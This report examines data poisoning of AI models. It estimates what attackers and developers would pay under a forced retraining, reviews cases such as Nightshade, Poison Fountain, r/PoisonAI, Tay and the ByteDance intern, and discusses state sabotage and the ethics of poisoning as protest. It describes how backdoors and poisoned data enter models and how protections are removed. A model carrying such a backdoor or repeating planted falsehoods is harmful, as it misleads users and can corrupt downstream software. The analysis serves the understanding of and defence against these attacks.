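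The laboratory's delay figure is based on an assumed loss of 1% of its revenue for 60 days. The laboratory trains a new base model every eight months and discovers the poison after four, so V is half the computing bill. The small developer trains a new base model once a year and also discovers the poison after four months. The fine-tuning company refreshes its model every six months and discovers the poison after three. Its computing bill is calculated by applying the formula to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens, so nearly all of its loss is staff time and delay.

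The frontier laboratory's expected cost depends most on p₁, the probability that enough poison gets into its training data. The cost ranges from $3,800 if p₁ is 0.1% to $380,000 if it is 10%. The range is this wide because outsiders don't know how the laboratories' filters treat comments or how much poison a model that large would need. At the central estimate, an attacker would spend about $17 billion, on average, for each retraining they forced. Even if the poison were certain to get in, the laboratory's expected cost would be only $3.8 million, slightly more than the cost of the campaign itself.

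The 10% chance that no cheaper repair is good enough is probably too high. In the invented insecure-code case in the first section, retraining was the cheapest response, at a total cost of $65 million. If retraining had a net cost of $380 million, it would have been worse than doing nothing. An expensive model is therefore harder to attack this way, because the poison has to be able to cause more harm before the developer will discard the model. Doubling the price of a training run doesn't double the expected loss, since it also lowers p₄.

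For the small developer, the chance of a cheaper repair matters most. The expected cost is $290 if p₄ is 2% and $8,700 if it is 60%. The developer can't put a filter in front of copies that other people run, and it may have nobody who knows how to remove a backdoor. But retraining wouldn't fix those copies either. The developer would have to persuade the people running them to switch to a new version, and a version repaired by fine-tuning would work as well as a retrained one.

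The fine-tuning company is the most likely to retrain, because starting again from the clean open model is its cheapest repair. Its expected loss depends mainly on how much money it loses while the model is out of service. If it can switch back to last month's version immediately, the delay costs nothing and the expected loss falls to about $1,600. If the model runs a product that has to close for two weeks, at a loss of $500,000, the expected loss rises to $29,000.

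### A good ratio can mean a small loss

If the attack on the frontier laboratory succeeded, the developer would lose about 110 dollars for every dollar the attacker spent. But because the attack could fail, the expected loss is only about two cents per dollar spent. The campaign would also reach other developers, since they crawl many of the same pages, but the expected losses of ten such laboratories would total only $760,000. If software cut the price of each post to one cent, the campaign would cost about $230,000, still more than any single laboratory's expected loss.

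False ratings give the attacker a much better ratio of damage to spending. The attacker spends $150 to impose an expected cost of $2,700, or $18 for each dollar spent. But few people would run a legal risk to cost a company $2,700, and even a successful attack would cost it only about $50,000. An attacker could repeat the attack against many companies, but would need a new account and new ratings for each one, and the companies would start to check their ratings.

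The gibberish backdoor also gives an attacker a good ratio of damage to cost against a frontier laboratory, as long as the attacker isn't trying to force a retraining. Suppose there is a 1.5% chance that the backdoor gets in, works and is discovered, and that the investigation, corrective training and remaining harm then cost $3 million. The campaign cost $1,600 and the expected loss is $45,000, which a company with Anthropic's revenue earns in about 20 seconds.

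A forced retraining could ruin a small developer but not a frontier laboratory. The frontier laboratory would lose $380 million, or about two days' revenue. The small developer would lose $2.9 million, which could be its entire training budget for the year, and it might have to give up on the model instead of retraining it. However, a campaign aimed at a small developer would cost the attacker more than the developer could lose. The danger to small developers therefore comes from poison aimed at somebody else, or from an attacker with much cheaper access, such as a supplier.

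### What developers pay when nobody attacks

Developers pay for filters and checks every year, whether or not anyone tries to poison their data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so running a language model with eight billion parameters over ten trillion tokens would cost about $360,000. Staff would cost more than computing. A team of ten specialists at $500,000 each would bring the total to about $5.4 million a year, not counting the value of the good text that filters discard by mistake.

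The team's annual cost is about 70 times the $76,000 that the laboratory expects to lose to a single campaign, but that loss is small partly because of the team's work. If the chance of enough poison getting in rose from 2% to 20% without the team's checks, the expected loss would be $760,000 per campaign. The team would then prevent about $680,000 of losses per campaign and pay for itself with eight campaigns a year. Nobody has reported anything close to eight campaigns on that scale, so a developer would find it hard to justify the team by the risk of forced retraining alone. The better reasons are that the same checks protect customers from attackers who want to use a backdoor, and that they improve the data.

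Delay can cost more than the team does. If holding back a release costs a frontier laboratory 1% of its revenue, as in the worked case, an extra week of backdoor tests costs $13 million each time. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow releases. A laboratory that ran its backdoor tests during those reviews, or on checkpoints during training, would avoid most of the extra delay. Testing checkpoints would also give it a chance to find the poison before paying for the whole run.

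## Who has tried to impose costs this way, and with what result

No developer has publicly reported retraining a large language model because someone poisoned its data. But several groups have tried to make AI development more expensive by spoiling the data, and some have explained why. Most want developers to stop using their work or want to make a chatbot give embarrassing answers, though a few want to damage AI itself.

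### Nightshade and the price of scraping

The best-known tool, Nightshade, targets image generators. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng of the University of Chicago led its development. Artists can run it on their pictures before posting them, and it makes changes that people barely notice but teach a model to mistake the subject for something else. Zhao gave the example, on a University of Chicago podcast, of a cow in a field that looks to the model like a 1960s car. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws a car when a user asks for a cow.

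*Nightshade* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the results of a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, then one of the best open image generators. So few were enough because most subjects appear in only a tiny fraction of the training pictures. The damage also spread to related subjects, and attacking hundreds of subjects at once made the model much worse at drawing anything.

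Those results came from further training a finished model on about 100,000 clean pictures. Attacking 250 subjects with 100 pictures each would add 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of the new training data. A model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures would see many more clean pictures of each subject, so an attacker would probably need far more poison.

Zheng said on the podcast that the aim is to make scraped pictures so expensive to deal with that companies find it cheaper to pay for them. Zhao gave a similar account in Axios' *“Poison pill” could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images*, and conceded that a developer with a damaged model could go back to an older one. Nightshade would make new models harder to build, but the developer could still sell the older one.

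Deterring scraping is easier than forcing a retraining because it can succeed before any training happens. If a developer detects the altered pictures and leaves them out, the artist has kept their work out of the model, even though an attacker who wanted a retraining would have failed. *Nightshade* makes the same argument, noting that even a perfect detector would only turn the tool into a "do-not-train" filter. Publicity also helps artists, but it would expose an attempt to force a retraining before it could work.

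Getting paid is harder. If checking a picture costs a hundredth of a cent, a developer could screen five billion pictures for $500,000, while licensing them at ten cents each would cost $500 million. It would buy licences only for pictures it badly needed and couldn't replace. *Nightshade* suggests that large owners could work together. Disney, for example, could protect its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies over pictures of mermaids. Such owners would have more bargaining power than a single artist, because customers would notice if a model couldn't draw famous characters.

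Artists get neither result if developers can remove the changes and use the pictures anyway. LightShed, a program published in 2025, estimates the changes and subtracts them. Its makers reported that it detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes using it on pictures treated with Nightshade, Glaze, or both. Glaze is the Chicago team's tool against imitation of an artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that simple processing, such as adding noise and then upscaling the picture, could defeat Glaze. A newer version of Glaze made more visible changes but did no better in a test on one artist's cartoons. Artists can't update copies that have already been downloaded, so the protection on those copies has to withstand every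 removal tool released later.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. There is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial model. Commercial image generators have kept improving since then, which makes serious general damage unlikely, but a developer might have fixed a problem with its model's images of one subject without outsiders knowing.

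### Poison Fountain

The makers of Poison Fountain publicised the service in January 2026. It generates faulty code and text, which website owners can set their sites to send to AI crawlers. The makers consider machine intelligence a threat to the human species and want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An anonymous member said the group works for major American AI companies, but Landymore gives no other evidence of this.

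In August 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples of the service's output and checked 322 by hand. Of those, 68% contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. A public set of code filters kept nearly all the code samples, about the same share as it kept of genuine code, because the filters check a program's form and not whether it works. Results for ordinary text varied widely between sets of filters.

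A bigger obstacle is getting crawlers to collect the output. In the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from its developer's own site. They also checked one site that somebody else had connected to the service, and it was not in the archive. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, since site owners can choose which crawlers to send to the service, but the companies don't publish what they collect.

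Fourteen documents could hardly affect a large model. The service spreads its errors over many subjects instead of repeating one trigger, so even 250 of its documents would not plant the kind of backdoor that 250 documents sharing a trigger did. Matching the 0.1% dose that shifted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' small models would take 15 million documents of 1,000 tokens each in a 15-trillion-token training set, about a million times as many as Common Crawl stored. Fluent errors may do more harm than random noise, which models tolerate well, because fluent errors are hard for a model to distinguish from real text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on the output, so its effect is unknown.

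AI companies can also track the project easily, because its developer announces new versions on a public Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain, and wrote more than half of the posts there. Companies can block the addresses mentioned on the forum. The service generates new text for every request, so searching a dataset for known copies would miss most of its output, but records of where each page came from would help find it.

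Crawler tarpits impose a cost more directly, by trapping crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of a tarpit called Iocaine. Each request revealed more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 remained unvisited when they stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests. The crawler exhausted a comparable site of real text after 395 requests. A developer can limit the waste by capping the number of pages its crawler takes from each site.

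Junk from a tarpit can also end up in a released training set. Researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. A single page of nonsense gives a developer no reason to retrain a model.

### Wrong search answers and poisoned models

A separate Reddit forum, r/PoisonAI, has had more visible results. Its members post absurd stories as if they were true, hoping AI systems will repeat them. Its anonymous moderator founded it in January 2026 and told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the only reason was hatred of generative AI (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026). Exame counted 34,000 members in August, while AdNews reported 46,000 (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

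In June, users of the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI-generated answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of the forum had invented the story, and a website posing as a local news station had repeated it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited this website and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its AI feature, and corrected the answer.

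OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the false answer to poisoned training data. This is almost certainly wrong, because DuckDuckGo's AI feature gave the answer within 18 days of the invented death and cited current web pages, and DuckDuckGo could correct it quickly. In Exame, the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand says the model may have worked correctly on false information from the search.

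The same confusion appears elsewhere. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented article about the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, far too soon for anyone to have trained new models on it. 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search* describes Cornell University research on how ordinary users' posts can mislead AI tools that search the web for answers.

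A developer can usually tell the two problems apart by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from the pages the search found.

The jokes could still enter training data later. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its conversations, according to Exame, and Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts are clearly satire. A developer can exclude the whole forum, since its content is clear from its name, but copies on other websites would be harder to find.

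### Tay and the ByteDance intern

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest case of hostile users making a company withdraw a model. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. The company took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe in detail.

Only part of this may have been data poisoning. Some of Tay's worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to repeat, which involved no learning. Others seem to have come from what Tay had learned in conversation. Microsoft replaced Tay with a more cautious chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, but Tay was a small experiment that cost very little compared with a modern language model. Today's developers generally collect and filter conversations before training on them, so users can't change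 a released model within hours.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training in a research project. Online reports claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It sued him for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million), which suggests a much smaller loss than the online reports claimed, and a Beijing court accepted the case that November.

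An anonymous open letter alleged that he had changed shared training software, including the code that loads data, and had stopped colleagues' experiments at random. It also alleged that he attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault and used what he heard to adjust the attack. ByteDance did not accuse him of planting false text. If the letter is accurate, the sabotage wasted computing and staff time, but the team could have rerun its experiments on the same data after removing the bad code.

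The table compares these attempts with the four conditions for a forced retraining.

| Attempt | Poison in the training data | Damage the developer cares about | Discovery after training | No cheaper repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Likely in some image collections | Shown only in experiments | No public case | No evidence |
| Poison Fountain | 14 documents in a web archive, none traced to a trained model | Not measured | No public case | No evidence |
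| r/PoisonAI | Not shown | False search answers | Yes, but the fault was in the search results | No, DuckDuckGo corrected the answer |
| Tay | Probably, through conversations | Yes | Yes, within a day | Unclear, Microsoft withdrew it and later launched another chatbot |
| ByteDance | None alleged | Yes, though the amount is disputed | No, the interference happened during training | No, the team could remove the bad code |

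Tay is the closest example, because it learned from strangers while it was running and cost little to abandon. Developers of large models have since moved away from this kind of live learning, and their models cost more to abandon.

### Sabotage between states

A government might spend far more than a protester to delay a rival's AI project. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals would act if a state tried to dominate them by building AI far beyond human ability. Their methods could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centres, and include having insiders tamper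 with training data.

Critics doubt that the threat would work reliably. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to a breakthrough, so they might miss one or attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is imperfect but still the best option available.

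Poisoning the web would suit this purpose poorly. A state that saw a rival approaching a breakthrough would need to act within days or weeks, but planted text takes months to reach a model. The state also couldn't aim the text at one country. American and Chinese developers crawl many of the same pages, so it might poison its own companies' models too. And it would learn little about whether the attack had worked, especially if the rival kept its most advanced model secret.

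The threat would also be hard to use as a deterrent. A state would have to convince its rival that the sabotage will work, but proof of a backdoor would help the rival repair the model. Cutting off a data centre's power has a more visible effect but carries a much greater risk of war.

Poisoning has the one advantage of being easy to deny, so a state might use it for a slow campaign rather than for deterrence. An insider would still be more useful, because they could see the project's schedule and interfere with the training software at the right moment. Judging by Olmo 3's timetable, even forcing a retraining might delay the developer by only a couple of months.

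States have a stronger reason to influence models than to ruin them. heise's *Like peeing in the sea* describes reports that Russia runs many websites to feed chosen information to AI models through training and live searches. The campaign depends on people continuing to use and trust the models. If a developer discovered the false material and withdrew its model, that would end the influence.

### Is poisoning a fair form of protest?

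Supporters of poisoning cite the imbalance between AI companies and the people whose work those companies use. Zhao points out on the podcast that a company can ignore its own opt-out list, and an artist has no technical way to prove that it did. A lawsuit takes years and costs more than most artists can afford. Thomson calls poisoning an innovative answer to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

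In *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (Stuff, 2026), three researchers at Monash University compare data poisoning with earlier protests and industrial sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They cite the philosopher John Rawls and argue that breaking the law can be justified when lawful practices cause serious injustice. But Rawls described civil disobedience as a public act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. The Chicago team published Nightshade under their own names, which fits that description better than Poison Fountain's anonymous campaign does.

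The Monash researchers also acknowledge the main objection, that people trust AI systems too much. If poisoning works, it will harm some users who follow a wrong answer, including people who never chose to use AI. Protesters who post faulty code can't prevent it from ending up in a hospital's software. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more exposed than the large chatbots, because their systems often rely on narrower data and have fewer checks.

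Small developers are also likely to suffer more than large ones. OpenAI can pay for licensed data and a team to check it, while a university group may depend on Common Crawl and public datasets made from it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the output of protest tools in these sources. Supporters could reply that small companies scrape without permission too, and Zhao says that they face even less public pressure to honour an opt-out. That justifies acting against those companies, but poisoning a public dataset also affects researchers who have done nothing wrong.

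Whom the poison harms depends on how an artist or site owner uses it. Artists who alter their own pictures, and say so, harm only developers who take the pictures anyway. The same is largely true of a site owner who sends faulty code only to crawlers that ignore a clear refusal, though the code may still spread. Poison Fountain's own site gives no such refusal, even to crawlers that check for one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that it returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, the file where websites state which pages crawlers may visit.

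People who mainly want to keep their work out of AI models have less harmful options. Since July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. The heise article recommends Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing problem. This takes little computing for an ordinary reader, but it adds up for a company that sends millions of requests. Anubis raises the crawler owner's costs without putting false information into anyone's model.

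On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to honour a single instruction that site owners can use to refuse AI training. The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* reports that the promise followed publishers' complaints and lawsuits, and does not mention poisoning as a reason. Anthropic has begun to follow the instruction, and the others plan to do so over the coming months. The instruction won't remove data the companies have already collected, as Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* reports, and it doesn't bind developers who haven't signed up. Artists may still want to use Nightshade against those developers, but poisoning every developer's data is harder to justify when the largest companies obey a refusal.
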